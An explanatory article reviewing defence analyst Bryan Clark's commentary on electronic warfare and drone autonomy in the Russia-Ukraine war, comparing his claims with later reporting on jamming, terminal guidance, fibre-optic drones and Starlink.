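# Bryan Clark on drone warfare in Ukraine and its lessons for autonomy

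## Who is Bryan Clark, and what has he written about drones in Ukraine?

Bryan Clark is an American defence analyst and retired Navy submariner. He directs the Center for Defense Concepts and Technology at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, and works mainly on naval operations, electronic warfare and uncrewed vehicles. Since early 2022 he has written and spoken about the war in Ukraine, often with Dan Patt, an aerospace engineer at the same centre.

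Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, and both armies have since come to rely on drones. These are aircraft, boats, submarines or ground vehicles with no one aboard, steered by a remote operator or by their own software. Most depend on radio, and an enemy can often stop them by drowning out or faking the signals, so the two sides also fight over the radio spectrum. Clark's writing on Ukraine deals with that fight and with how much a drone should be able to do when its operator cannot reach it. He usually writes for American readers and looks to Ukraine for lessons for US forces, especially for a possible war with China over Taiwan.

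### Clark and Patt

According to *Bryan Clark*, his Hudson Institute staff biography, Clark served in submarines as an enlisted sailor and then as an officer, and was chief engineer and operations officer at the Navy's nuclear power training unit. He worked on the Navy's headquarters staff from 2004 to 2011, both before and after retiring from the service in 2008, and led studies there that emphasized modelling, simulation and strategic planning. He then became special assistant to the chief of naval operations, the Navy's most senior officer, working on undersea warfare and on new initiatives for using and contesting the electromagnetic spectrum. From 2013 to 2019 he was at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, another Washington think tank, where he led studies for several Pentagon offices, including the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky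 long-term military research.

Patt came to the subject from robotics. According to Hudson Institute's *Dan Patt*, he has a doctorate in aerospace engineering and co-founded and ran Vecna Robotics, which makes warehouse robots. At DARPA he was deputy director of the Strategic Technology Office and launched an initiative called Mosaic Warfare, based on the idea that commanders should fight with many simple units they can recombine like tiles. Warehouse robotics also appears in the pair's later work. When Clark explained to Congress how the Pentagon should bring in drones, his main analogy was a parcel-sorting hub that rearranges its work around simple robots.

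Clark knows the radio spectrum and how the Pentagon plans, and Patt knows how to make machines work together. Both write about the land war in Ukraine as outside observers, and neither biography mentions service in a ground army or a drone unit.

### The texts, from 2022 to 2026

In January 2022, before the invasion, Clark and Patt published *Russia Is Teaching a Master Class in ‘Decision-Centric' Warfare* in Defense One while Russian troops were massing near the border. "Decision-centric" warfare means, roughly, winning by leaving the enemy's commanders with bad choices instead of by destroying their forces one by one. Clark and Patt took the Russian build-up as an example and told Pentagon leaders to learn from it.

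After the Russian advance on Kyiv failed, Clark and Patt asked in *Ukraine Embraces the ‘Messy Middle’ to Win the Drone War* why Ukraine was getting so much more out of its drones than Russia was. They credited both technology and Ukrainian troops' embrace of partly automated drones, the "messy middle" of the title. They wrote the article for the magazine The National Interest in 2022, probably no earlier than 16 May, the date of a photograph in Hudson's copy.

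Clark alone wrote the most technical of these texts, *The Fall and Rise of Russian Electronic Warfare*, for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In it, he set out to explain why Russian jammers did so little around Kyiv and were starting to matter more in the east. He dated his writing to "five months into the war", or about July 2022.

In 2023, Patt and Clark turned to what US forces should do. *Unalone and Unafraid*, their Hudson report, proposes that the armed services start with existing drones and adapt tactics to those drones. The title plays on "alone and unafraid", military slang for operating without support; the proposed drones would work in groups, with other drones and with crewed ships and aircraft. The report's examples come from the US Navy. Its summary mentions Ukraine only as a comparison, suggesting that American troops could use drones to widen their range of tactics,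 as Ukrainians already do.

Clark made much the same case to Congress that autumn. *Outside Perspectives on the DoD's Replicator Program*, his written statement for a House subcommittee hearing on 19 October 2023, assessed Replicator, the Pentagon's new plan to field thousands of drones within two years. It too gives Ukraine only a few lines, but they matter to his argument because he used them to claim that Ukraine's aim in fielding drones was adaptability rather than sheer numbers.

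Since then he has mostly talked about the war in interviews. In February 2025 he was a guest on The Drone Ultimatum, a podcast about military drones, for the episode *Unmanned Surface Vessels, Drone Swarms, & Deterring China* (2025). The episode runs for more than seventy minutes, with a little over three on Ukraine and nearly eleven on uncrewed boats. He also discussed Russian drones, among other things, in an episode of ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on technology and security, published on 6 October 2025 (Schneider, 2025, *Second Breakfast*).

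Clark described the front much more closely in a later appearance on ChinaTalk, *Ukraine's Forward Drone Line*, which dates from mid-May 2026 or after. The episode covered infantry who spend six months underground without seeing the sun, a battlefield where small arms cause 2 percent of casualties, and drone teams that have replaced the infantry as the army's forward line.

In other interviews, Clark uses the war to make a wider argument. In *How Prepared is the United States for War in the Indo-Pacific?*, a podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, he draws lessons from Ukraine and the Middle East for a war in Asia. On a weekly Hudson Institute podcast, he presented Ukraine as a case of resourceful warfare built around software. He has also kept up his older speciality, and discusses his report on fielding cyber and electronic warfare equipment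 at scale in From the Crows’ Nest's *How to Foster Private Sector Innovation In EMSO*. His newest report, which he presented in November 2026, is about the design of the US Navy's fleet.

### What kind of evidence this is

These works are commentary, policy analysis and testimony. Clark discusses the fighting most in two magazine articles from the first months of the war, which draw largely on public reporting. He refers to widely circulated videos of Russian convoys stuck on the roads near Kyiv, and opens with the capture of a Krasukha-4, a large Russian jamming system that retreating soldiers had left behind. Neither article reports a visit to the front, an interview with a drone crew or a count of drones lost to jamming.

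Clark and Patt hedged several of their claims about drones in Ukraine. They wrote that Ukraine's Turkish-built TB2 drones "reportedly" helped to sink the Moskva, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, and that the Ukrainians "appear to" have flown them on pre-planned routes to confuse the ship's air defences. They also wrote that Russian troops "appear to" treat drones as tools, while Ukrainians treat them as teammates. This contrast is a large part of their explanation for Ukraine's early advantage, but it is an inference, made from a distance, about how the two armies think.

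Public reports can also support opposite conclusions. At the 2023 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Can It Work?* (2024), another witness, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, cited reports that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month and replacing them with cheap commercial ones. He took this as evidence for the value of mass, nearly the reverse of what Clark had written in his statement.

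Clark and Patt's early articles lack testimony from nearer the front. In a ChinaTalk conversation about Ukraine's drone war, one speaker relayed a brigade commander's estimates that artillery caused 90 percent of casualties in the summer of 2023 and that drones now cause 80 percent. These estimates are one officer's impression.

Several commercial and government ties are relevant to this work. The page for Clark's interview on The Drone Ultimatum promotes Allen Control Systems, a company that makes weapons for shooting down drones. According to the Hudson Institute, Patt supports strategy at STR, a national security technology firm, and works with the automation and technology investment practice of Thomas H. Lee Partners. Clark told the subcommittee that he and his colleagues had just done a study for the US Navy and were doing another with Australia's defence department. In his written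 statement, he presented Australia's approach to drones as a model and disclosed the working relationship in the same paragraph.

These connections matter more when judging Clark's advice than his military history. Companies that build drones, or the software that links them, stand to gain if the Pentagon buys more of both, but it is hard to see who would profit from a particular explanation of why the Krasukha-4 failed.

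### Electronic warfare and a drone's radio links

Electronic warfare means using radio and other electromagnetic energy to disrupt, deceive or locate an enemy, and protecting one's own signals. Clark divides it, as US military doctrine does, into electronic attack, electronic support and electronic protection.

The best-known form of electronic attack is jamming, in which a transmitter overpowers the signals that an enemy radio or radar needs to receive. As a drone flies away from its operator and towards an enemy jammer, the operator's signal weakens and the jamming grows stronger, until the drone's receiver can no longer pick out the commands. Satellite navigation is especially easy to jam because the satellites are some 20,000 kilometres away and their signals are faint by the time they arrive. Clark gives the example of the Russian R-330Zh Zhitel, a jammer that can reportedly shut down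 GPS, satellite communications and mobile-phone networks within a radius of tens of kilometres.

Electronic attack also includes deception, where the attacker sends a false signal in place of the expected one. During the fighting in eastern Ukraine before 2022, Russian forces used Leer-3, a system that works through small Orlan-10 drones, to take over the local mobile network and send fake orders to Ukrainian troops. Deception that imitates satellite navigation signals is usually called spoofing. While a jammed receiver gives no position, a spoofed one gives a wrong position that looks right, so the drone may fly off course with nothing to warn the operator.

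Electronic support means detecting enemy transmissions, identifying the equipment that sends them and locating it, often so that artillery can fire at it. One Russian system, the Moskva-1, can track ships and aircraft without transmitting anything, by picking up ordinary television and radio broadcasts that reflect off them.

Electronic protection covers the defences against all of this, such as narrow beams, low power and signals that resist jamming. Clark describes the SINCGARS combat radio, which NATO countries sent to Ukraine in large numbers. It changes frequency up to 100 times a second across a band from 30 to 88 megahertz. That band holds 2,320 channels, each 25 kilohertz wide, so a jammer has to follow the hops or spread its power thinly over the whole range.

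A typical drone has two links that an enemy can attack. The control link carries the operator's commands to the drone and usually brings video back. The navigation link is the satellite signal the drone uses to work out its position. Without GPS, a pilot with good video can often steer by landmarks. A drone that loses its control link but still has good GPS can fly a stored route, though nobody can redirect it. According to Clark, Russian units attacked both links, jamming GPS reception on everything from the TB2 to small commercial quadcopters and interfering with the TB2's radar and communications.

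Engineers can respond to jamming by moving more of the work on board the drone or by removing the radio. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, the analyst Kateryna Bondar said that artificial intelligence on these drones serves mainly to overcome jamming and spoofing, and that Ukrainian developers had found a much simpler solution, a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable.

### Autonomy as a matter of degree

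Clark defined autonomy for Congress in 2023 as "the degree to which a system can be self-governing", or can carry out a task without outside support. By this definition, it makes little sense to sort drones into autonomous and non-autonomous. Clark called the popular label "autonomous" an overstatement because every drone relies on other parts of the force for something, such as navigation or logistics. Crewed ships and aircraft also rely on other parts of the force, though usually less than drones do.

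The year before, he and Patt had argued more practically that one should ask how much intervention an aircraft needs, of what kind, and how often. A Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, can fly for a day without any, while a Reaper needs a crew at the controls on the ground. Most of the drones that interested them in Ukraine fell between these two.

In the testimony, Clark also described the limits in terms of how complicated a machine's job is and how long the machine must do it alone. The complexity depends on how many things the software has to control at once, a number set by the job but limited by the hardware. He gave the example of driverless cars in 2023, which could make short trips in a well-mapped city but could not drive for long in unfamiliar surroundings without help. A long and complicated task may be beyond any available drone, while a shorter or simpler version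 is feasible today.

This is a broader notion than the one in most arguments about autonomous weapons, which focus on whether a person decides to use force. A drone might fly a hundred kilometres unaided but still need an operator's permission to attack, while another might need a pilot for almost the whole flight and then steer itself into the target. Clark addressed the decision to kill separately, when answering a question at the House Armed Services Committee hearing. He said the Pentagon's new rules on autonomous weapons meant that Replicator would need ways for commanders and operators to decide whether a drone should use lethal force. He called that "not trivial" and expected the software work to continue after the drones were in service.

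## How does Clark explain the effect of electronic warfare on the war?

Clark attributes the effect of electronic warfare mostly to where the two armies were and how they moved. Russia's jammers achieved little while its army was advancing on Kyiv along several roads at once. Largely the same equipment worked much better a few months later, when the army had settled behind a fairly fixed front in the east. Clark made this argument in a July 2022 IEEE Spectrum article, and much of what he has said about jamming since then builds on it.

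The early failure was surprising because Russia had invested so much in electronic warfare. In The War Zone's *Russia’s Electronic Warfare Capabilities Have Had Mixed Results Against Ukraine*, Withington (2022) quotes a saying that supposedly comes from Soviet and Russian army doctrine: "Attrit a third, jam a third, and the final third will collapse." Clark writes that each of Russia's five military districts had an electronic warfare brigade of several hundred soldiers, which could operate over hundreds of kilometres. Each manoeuvre brigade also had an electronic warfare company of about 100 soldiers with a range of about 50 kilometres. Yet in February 2022, he wrote, Russian electronic warfare "was a no-show". Ukrainian troops did not face the jamming they had experienced in the Donbas, and Ukraine's leaders kept communicating with the outside world.

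### Why the jammers did so little around Kyiv

Clark begins by explaining why Russia could not jam Ukrainian radios and radars well ahead of its troops. Most of the signals involved travel in nearly straight lines, so a jammer on a truck cannot reach far over the horizon, while one on an aircraft can. But shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from NATO countries and years of poor funding for Russian pilot training and maintenance kept most Russian jets and helicopters out of the fight. Drones could have carried jammers instead, as they had in the Donbas, but their operators controlled them by line-of-sight radio, so they could not go far ahead either.

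That left short-range jammers travelling with the columns. The columns were on several separate routes with Ukrainian units between them, so jamming the Ukrainians would also have cut off radio contact for nearby Russian units. Clark compares this to the First World War, when radio operators found that they could block a frequency by transmitting noise on it, but then could not use it themselves.

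He also says that the columns moved too slowly for good jamming, yet did not stay still long enough to use equipment that has to be stationary. In an air campaign, jammers, targets and friendly forces change positions quickly, so any disruption to one's own side soon passes, and at some moments a jammer is well placed to disrupt only the enemy. Columns moving at the speed of their fuel trucks got few such moments. The large Krasukha-4 has to stop and set up before it can jam radars on aircraft and satellites, but the columns kept moving. Withington likewise writes that the Russian army designed its systems for use when stationary, to create a "bubble" under which other troops could fight.

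Russia's attempts to find Ukrainian troops by their radio and phone signals also went badly. Russian units searched with the Leer-3, as they had done in the Donbas, but the area around Kyiv has many more people. The operators could not tell soldiers' transmissions from those of civilian mobile phones, so they had no targets to pass to the artillery.

The last cause Clark gives is the SINCGARS radio, which was hard to jam because it hopped between frequencies. It also encrypted what soldiers said, whereas Ukraine's older radios were Russian-built and had backdoors for Russian intelligence.

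Of all these causes, self-jamming has the best outside support. The American broadcaster KTVZ reported that a November 2022 study by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, called the problem "electronic fratricide". According to the study, it was so bad that Russian forces scaled back their jamming to protect their own communications. They must therefore have been jamming already, so "no-show" is too strong. Jack Watling of RUSI went further in the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2024), saying that the Russians had held a significant advantage in electronic warfare throughout the war. *The Underwhelming Performance Of Russian Land Forces Electronic Warfare*, a study of the period up to 6 April 2022, is closer to Clark's view. It describes Russia's largest ever combat deployment of such systems but, as the title indicates, judges their performance underwhelming.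 Clark's phrase is fair about the results near Kyiv, but it wrongly suggests that the equipment was absent.

Clark's claim about radios is weaker. He says that SINCGARS had reached nearly every Ukrainian ground unit, but also that soldiers fell back on mobile phones and unencrypted radios when they had no working SINCGARS. A year later, Russian forces were apparently decrypting Ukrainian messages sent over encrypted Motorola radios in real time, according to a RUSI report quoted by UAS Vision. Withington says Ukraine's army had learned from the fighting since 2014 to rely less on the radio spectrum, a cause that Clark leaves out. Where jamming did work, runners and dispatch riders carried the messages.

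### What a stable front changed

Once Russia gave up on Kyiv and concentrated on the east and south, a clear line separated Russian and Ukrainian troops. Russia could now jam Ukrainian signals with less risk to its own radios. Listening for signals also became more useful, because Russian operators could assume that any signal from across the line was military and send its position to the artillery. Clark put Russia's advantage in artillery at roughly ten to one.

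The Krasukha-4 could now stay in one place on Russian-held ground. Crews used it against Ukraine's TB2 drones, which made it harder for Ukraine to find Russian guns. Smaller units jammed GPS with the Zhitel. By July, at least three of Russia's five electronic warfare brigades were in Ukraine.

Some of the causes remained. Russia still could not send aircraft deep into Ukraine to jam, and Clark wrote that SINCGARS was still hard to intercept. But the stable front helped Russia because its jammers no longer needed to reach as far. CTV News' *Deadly secret*, an Associated Press story from early June 2022, reported that shorter and easier-to-defend supply lines also let Russia bring its equipment closer to the fighting. Withington makes the same point, while Clark mentions it only briefly.

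A fixed front also exposed the jammers. A large jammer has to transmit powerfully to drown out other signals, so receivers in two places can each take a bearing on it and locate it where the bearings cross. Clark wrote that Ukrainian troops had used American receivers to find systems such as the Krasukha-4 and the Leer-3, and had then attacked them with rockets, artillery and drones. Russian soldiers were also easy to eavesdrop on and jam because many used mobile phones or unencrypted radios.

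The fighting along the Dnipro river the next year followed the same pattern. According to The Daily Beast's *The Most Critical Weapon in Ukraine and Israel Isn’t Guns. It’s Electronics*, Russian jamming improved as the war slowed in late 2022 and crews dug in across the south. From June 2023, Ukrainian forces located some of the jammers and hit them with precision bombs and drones, before marines began crossing the river in October. But Russian crews could make this harder by moving. The Kyiv Independent reported that Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, described a multi-tiered Russian system whose parts kept changing position.

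### The earlier article with Patt

In the National Interest article, probably written some weeks earlier, Clark and Patt called Russian jammers "largely ineffective". They added that Russian troops had to shoot down Ukrainian drones with missiles that cost far more than the drones.

Much of the difference is due to timing. Withington dates the upsurge in Russian jamming to June 2022. In the Associated Press story, a member of the Ukrainian drone group Aerorozvidka said of the Russians in the east, "They are jamming everything their systems can reach." If Clark and Patt were writing in the second half of May, most of their evidence came from the failed advance on Kyiv.

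But the two articles also give different reasons. Clark and Patt credited the radios and sensors in Ukraine's foreign-designed drones, and Ukrainian crews who let partly automated drones operate with less radio contact. A stable front does not remove either advantage. Yet by July Clark was reporting that Russian jammers could disable the TB2, one of the drones he and Patt had praised. He had therefore moved from an explanation based on equipment and how crews used it to one based mainly on the forces' positions, and the later explanation fits the rest of 2022 better.

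### Power, size and "electronic weather"

Clark later put more weight on the design of the Russian equipment. He told Ling (2024), for the Wired article *The Invisible Russia-Ukraine Battlefield*, that Russia's systems were "not very mobile, not very distributed", and that its small number of big systems "weren't really relevant in the fight" at the start. Ling adds that Moscow had spent years preparing for a war with NATO on a fairly static battlefield, with jammers meant for advanced aircraft and missiles. It planned to place armoured Infauna vehicles at the front, the Leer-3 about 15 miles back and the Krasukha-4 much further away.

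"When you get close to the front, you get electronic weather," Clark told Ling. GPS, mobile phones and Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, all stop working. He attributed this to barrage jamming, which transmits noise across a wide range of frequencies at once.

Barrage jamming takes a lot of power, and more power requires a bigger machine. In open air a signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a jammer needs four times the power to have the same effect twice as far away. Covering more frequencies also takes more power. A jammer that spreads its power evenly over the whole SINCGARS band puts only 1/2,320 of it into each channel. Clark concluded that a jammer can block nearly everything in a small area or a few things over a large one, but not necessarily both.

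Ukraine mostly chose small jammers in large numbers. Its Bukovel-AD fits on the back of a pickup truck. The head of Kvertus, a Ukrainian manufacturer, told Ling that the company had made tens of devices in 2022, hundreds in 2023 and thousands by March 2024.

The comparison to weather also fits because conditions vary so much along the front. In ChinaTalk's 2026 *WarTalk* episode on the forward drone line, the analyst Rob Lee told Clark that some drones that work in Zaporizhzhia fail around Pokrovsk, which has often had the heaviest jamming. Units near Pokrovsk had told Lee that they could use only fibre-optic drones.

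Clark applied the same reasoning about range to Starlink, which many Ukrainian drones now carry to get around other jamming. He assumed that Russia was jamming the downlink, the signal from satellite to drone, because jamming the satellites is very hard. Such a jammer might reach 10 kilometres, he said, and less in hilly country. Russia could protect a few valuable targets this way but probably could not make enough jammers to protect everything.

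Arithmetic supports him. A jammer with a range of 10 kilometres covers a circle of about 314 square kilometres. Russia would need at least 32 jammers to cover an area 100 kilometres long and 100 kilometres deep, and more in practice because circles can't fit together without gaps or overlaps. Russia has to defend roughly that depth, since Lee said that Ukrainian drones were doing serious damage to Russian supplies 50 to 100 kilometres behind the front.

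Starlink jammers also have the weakness that Clark saw in the Krasukha-4. Lee said that Russia tested two in 2024 and that both were destroyed; the centre of a jammed area shows roughly where the jammer is. A report in Low (2026) on a newer model, the Volna Kupol Garant, puts the price of a jammer at $1.5 million and calls such machines "big, expensive targets". Russia is now trying to combine Starlink jammers with radars, other jammers and interceptor drones, but Lee did not know whether it would succeed.

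### How many drones does jamming stop?

The best-known estimate of Ukraine's drone losses, about 10,000 a month, comes from Watling and Reynolds (2023) in *Meatgrinder*, a RUSI report published that May. They also estimated that Russia had at least one major electronic warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front.

The 10,000 figure covers drones lost for any reason, including gunfire and crashes, so it does not measure Russian jamming, though people often quote it that way. UAS Vision's account traces it to three unnamed Ukrainian officers. The report says that electronic warfare contributed to the losses but does not give its share. The density of jammers is better evidence for Clark's explanation, because it shows what Russia could do once the front had stopped moving.

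Watling and Reynolds' finding that the Russian systems tended not to "deconflict" their effects fits Clark's account less well. They meant that crews made little effort to avoid interfering with one another or with friendly signals. Clark had suggested that clear front lines made self-jamming less of a problem, but it seems that Russia also tolerated some of it.

An operator told Washington Monthly (2025) that a Ukrainian system called Specter could jam nearly three-quarters of the enemy drones heading for Sloviansk. This more recent figure is no firmer than the earlier ones, since it is one person's estimate for one system at one city. Ukrainian troops there could not jam fibre-optic drones at all. In *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen judged that interference with control links had not disabled Ukraine's fleet of small drones. He found video more vulnerable, since an FPV pilot who loses the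 picture cannot steer.

According to Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*, Ukrainian jamming had pushed Russia towards fibre-optic drones and jam-resistant mesh radios, which pass signals from one drone to another, by August 2026. A low loss rate to jamming could now mean either that the jammers work poorly or that they worked well enough to make the enemy change its drones.

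### Winning the airwaves and winning the war

Clark ended the 2022 article by arguing that "winning the airwaves does not equal winning the war". In his view, Russia had gained an advantage in the electromagnetic spectrum only because its plan to take Kyiv quickly had failed and it had turned to a slow war of attrition. Jamming a drone, he wrote, was not very different from shooting down an aircraft with guns. Russian receivers could pick up signals from beyond the horizon, but Russia was running short of the long-range missiles it needed to strike their sources. He thought Russia's advantage could quickly reverse if Ukraine, with Western support, regained control of its skies.

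The next two years of the war support his main point. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that Russia greatly expanded its use of drones and electronic warfare in the second year but could not turn its equipment advantage into operationally significant gains. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, similarly concluded that drones had given neither side a decisive edge, partly because both kept adapting.

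However, the comparison with guns understates the effect of jamming. In August 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, wrote that dense air defences and electronic warfare had for three years stopped both armies from using aircraft or drones to cut off supplies behind the front. Russia then adapted its drones to reach Ukraine's near rear, and the institute judged that this had probably helped Russian troops advance around Pokrovsk and several other towns. If so, jamming had been helping to keep whole supply routes open as well as bringing down individual drones.

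Electronic warfare can now also stop weapons that guns cannot. In *The Silent Electronic Battleground Shaping the Future of Warfare*, MacDonald and Nikolaienko (2026) reported for the Wall Street Journal that a Ukrainian unit called Night Watch says its Lima system diverted two Russian ballistic missiles from a government site in Kyiv into the Dnipro in 2026. Around the same time, navigation apps on many phones in the city showed their users' location as Peru.

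Some of the most important changes in the spectrum have come from access to Starlink rather than from jamming. In January 2026 Russia was using Starlink on its own drones and, by Lee's account, hitting trucks about 50 kilometres behind the front. SpaceX then blocked the Russian terminals.

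## Does jamming push drones toward onboard autonomy?

Jamming has pushed both armies to automate parts of a drone's flight, especially the final approach to a target an operator has already chosen. It has pushed them much less toward removing the operator, partly because crews found links that are harder to jam. This fits Clark and Patt's 2022 argument fairly well, because they expected drones to depend less on their links but did not expect them to do without operators.

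### The "messy middle"

Clark and Patt wrote that Russian troops used the Orlan-10 as an extra antenna for the Leer-3 system, sending it ahead to pick up or jam signals for a crew on the ground. A drone used this way needs a constant, high-quality link over a long distance, and Ukrainian counter-drone systems could stop it by attacking that link.

The Switchblade, a small American drone that flies into its target, can follow a planned route and look for possible targets by itself, but an operator has to judge whether to attack and give the order. Ukrainian crews could let it search a short distance for armour or artillery and then direct the strike. They needed less radio contact and could manage with a poorer signal, which made the drone less vulnerable to Russian jamming.

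The weakness of this scheme is that the operator has to give the order when the drone is near its target, often where jamming is strongest and the operator's signal is faintest. In most of the small attack drones that Ukraine later automated, a pilot instead flies the drone and finds the target, and software takes over for the attack. Clark and Patt were right that partial automation would reduce the need for contact, but automating the end of the flight turned out to matter most.

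Clark and Patt's account of the sinking of the Moskva is weaker evidence. They suggested that TB2 drones flew stored routes and that Ukrainian forces could use the drones' sensors to update the aim of their Neptune missiles whenever the drones had a connection. They gave no source for either claim, so the drones' part in the attack is best treated as unconfirmed. Even if the TB2s did follow stored routes, doing so is much simpler than searching for tanks.

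They concluded that the future of drone warfare lay between fully independent and remotely operated machines. This claim concerns how often a drone needs help, and it would be wrong only if drones became either fully independent or entirely remotely operated.

### Complexity and time

In his testimony to Congress, Clark (2023) plotted the two limits on a drone's autonomy: how many things it has to control and how long it must operate without help.

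A land mine is at the simple end. It has one control, which responds to contact, and it can last about 50 years. Clark put the Large Uncrewed Surface Vessel at the complex end. The US Navy wanted to use this ship as a missile launcher with nobody aboard. It would have to control many things at once for a long time, which Clark considered beyond available technology.

The longer a machine is left alone, the more likely it is to break down or meet a situation its designers did not foresee, so a complicated job can be feasible if it is short. Clark's example was a torpedo that attacks a submarine without receiving updates. For the Navy's ship, he suggested keeping the option of a crew and automating the ship only for short periods.

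The chart helps explain which kind of autonomy came first in Ukraine. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last kilometre in 36 seconds. During that time, the software has to keep one object in view and steer towards it, which is closer to what the torpedo does than to what the ship does. Patrolling for an hour and deciding which vehicles are Russian takes longer and is more complicated.

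However, the number of controlled quantities is a poor measure of how hard a target is to recognize. Both armies use decoys and camouflage, and a drone with simple controls can still mistake an inflatable tank for a real one. The land mine works for decades because it does not distinguish soldiers from civilians. Clark's chart shows whether a machine can carry out a task, but it does not address whether anyone should let the machine choose whom to kill.

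### Does terminal guidance work?

The best-known figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar. She describes systems in which the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and locks on. The software then tracks the target and steers the drone, though the pilot can make small corrections if the link still works. Small Russian jammers protect only the area within about 200 to 300 metres of a vehicle or position, so a drone that locks on from further out can finish the attack without its pilot. At 100 kilometres an hour, it covers that distance in 7 to 11 seconds.

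According to CSIS, autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, raising the rate from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. That multiple is right for a pilot who starts at 20 percent, but one who starts at 10 percent would see a seven- or eightfold gain. Bondar also reports that highly skilled pilots typically succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time. If guidance brought them to the same 70 to 80 percent, they would be 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely to succeed. Terminal guidance therefore helps inexperienced pilots most, and soldiers can learn to use it in a day or less.

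The figures come from Bondar's interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. People from several military organizations and companies agreed on the rates, but some of those she interviewed sell the equipment, and she does not report a count of flights or a comparison under equal conditions. She also writes that crews can now often use one or two drones per target, down from eight or nine. That fits the success rates, but it probably reflects the same people's experience, so it adds little independent support.

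Crews also expect the drone to strike only within a "reasonable radius", so a hit may disable a tank without destroying it. Few drones had such software at the time. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half a percent of the roughly 2 million drones it produced that year.

Stepanenko (2025) was more sceptical in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published by the Institute for the Study of War. She judged that neither army had used drones with AI or machine learning at scale by early June 2025. She described footage of a Russian Lancet-3 that locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such systems for almost two years called the technology "raw". He said it normally worked on fixed-wing drones, but crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to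 use it, and the drones had trouble following moving targets.

The two reports conflict on recognition range. Bondar gives an average of 1 kilometre in combat, while the manufacturer Stepanenko cites said that FPV cameras could not recognize targets at 500 metres. Different cameras and software could explain this. The broader findings are compatible, because a system may hit most of the targets it locks on to and still be rare. It also cannot help a drone that jamming brings down before the pilot has found a target.

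### The fibre-optic alternative

Fibre-optic drones are the main counterexample to the idea that jamming leads to autonomy. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries both the video and the pilot's commands, according to the U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones*. There is no radio link to jam, and the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact. The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's Fiber Optic Drone War* adds that the cable helps where terrain would interfere with radio control.

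Russia started using fibre-optic drones in the spring of 2024, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis paper *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia’s Battlefields*. Ukraine at first saw no need for them, then hurried to develop its own. Stepanenko linked their spread directly to problems with machine vision. Both armies struggled with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025, and turned to producing more fibre-optic ones. Russian developers had worked on both types, probably hoping to gain an advantage before machine vision was ready.

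Jamming thus led both armies to adopt a drone that needs its pilot for the whole flight. This complicates Clark and Patt's argument, which assumes that constant contact makes a drone vulnerable. The assumption holds for radio but much less for cable. In 2026, Clark asked Rob Lee whether everybody at the front had "devolved" to fibre-optic control. The word suggests he saw it as a step backwards, but it was often the better choice for crews facing heavy jamming.

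The cable adds weight and expense. At a CSIS event in May 2025, Bondar said that Ukrainian manufacturers claimed ranges of 40 to 50 kilometres, but that the heavy spool left much less room for payload. Lee told ChinaTalk that a 50-kilometre spool could cost $2,300 to $2,500 and that almost all the cable came from China. Bondar had priced an ordinary FPV drone at $200 to $1,000, so a long spool can cost more than twice as much as the drone.

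Starlink terminals, by comparison, cost about $500 each, and some Ukrainian units have started putting them on larger FPV drones instead of using cable. Like cable, Starlink counters jamming with a better connection. It gives crews more range than cable, but Russia can try to jam its radio signal, and SpaceX controls the service.

Neither cable nor Starlink much reduces the number of people needed to operate a drone. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 CSIS paper by Bondar and Matt Mande, puts the number at three to six for one FPV drone to hit a target: a pilot, someone watching the sensors and the radio spectrum, an engineer for the payload and a commander who approves the attack. Ukraine is short of soldiers, so it would have a reason to automate even if jamming stopped. Clark and Patt's 2022 argument was about vulnerable links and did not mention this reason.

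### What drones did by themselves in 2026

By mid-2026, target lock had become common on at least some kinds of drone. Lee told ChinaTalk that most of the attack drones he was discussing, which strike well behind the front, had some form of it for the last kilometre, though it was "not perfect". This is one analyst's observation, but it suggests much wider use than in 2024, when purchases were small.

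People can easily overstate a drone's autonomy, as they have with the Hornet, an attack drone made by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company. *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, described Hornets as fully AI-powered and said they had struck supply routes "without human intervention". In Lee's account, a pilot flies the Hornet and tells the software what kind of target to look for. The software then draws boxes around possible targets on the screen, some of which are false alarms. Lee's account is more credible because he has spoken to many of the units at the front and describes how the drone works in more detail.

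He also gave an economic reason why the software need not be very good. A Hornet costs less than $5,000, while the guided rockets that Ukraine previously used for such targets cost around $200,000. Ukraine can send 40 Hornets for the price of one rocket, and even if only 20 percent get through, eight will hit, though each does less damage than a rocket.

Assessments of the wider force differ. The KSE Institute (2025), part of the Kyiv School of Economics, wrote that drones were becoming "independent combat systems" and that Ukraine was already fielding some with target recognition, strike coordination and swarm intelligence. RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, published a year later, was more cautious. Drawing on his observations and conversations in Ukraine, Noah Sylvia found that Ukrainian drones and sensors often used machine vision to identify and track objects, or simple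 AI models to navigate when satellite signals failed. They rarely did more than these narrow tasks, especially when attacking.

Sylvia's best example is Sky Sentinel, a gun turret for shooting down drones. In theory it can fire by itself, but crews rarely if ever let it, and remote operators aim it instead. Ukrainian technicians and users told him that the autonomous mode was immature and largely ineffective, because they lacked good training data and Russia kept changing its long-range drones. Automation is likely to have even more trouble picking out camouflaged vehicles on the ground than it has with a fixed gun and a target against the sky.

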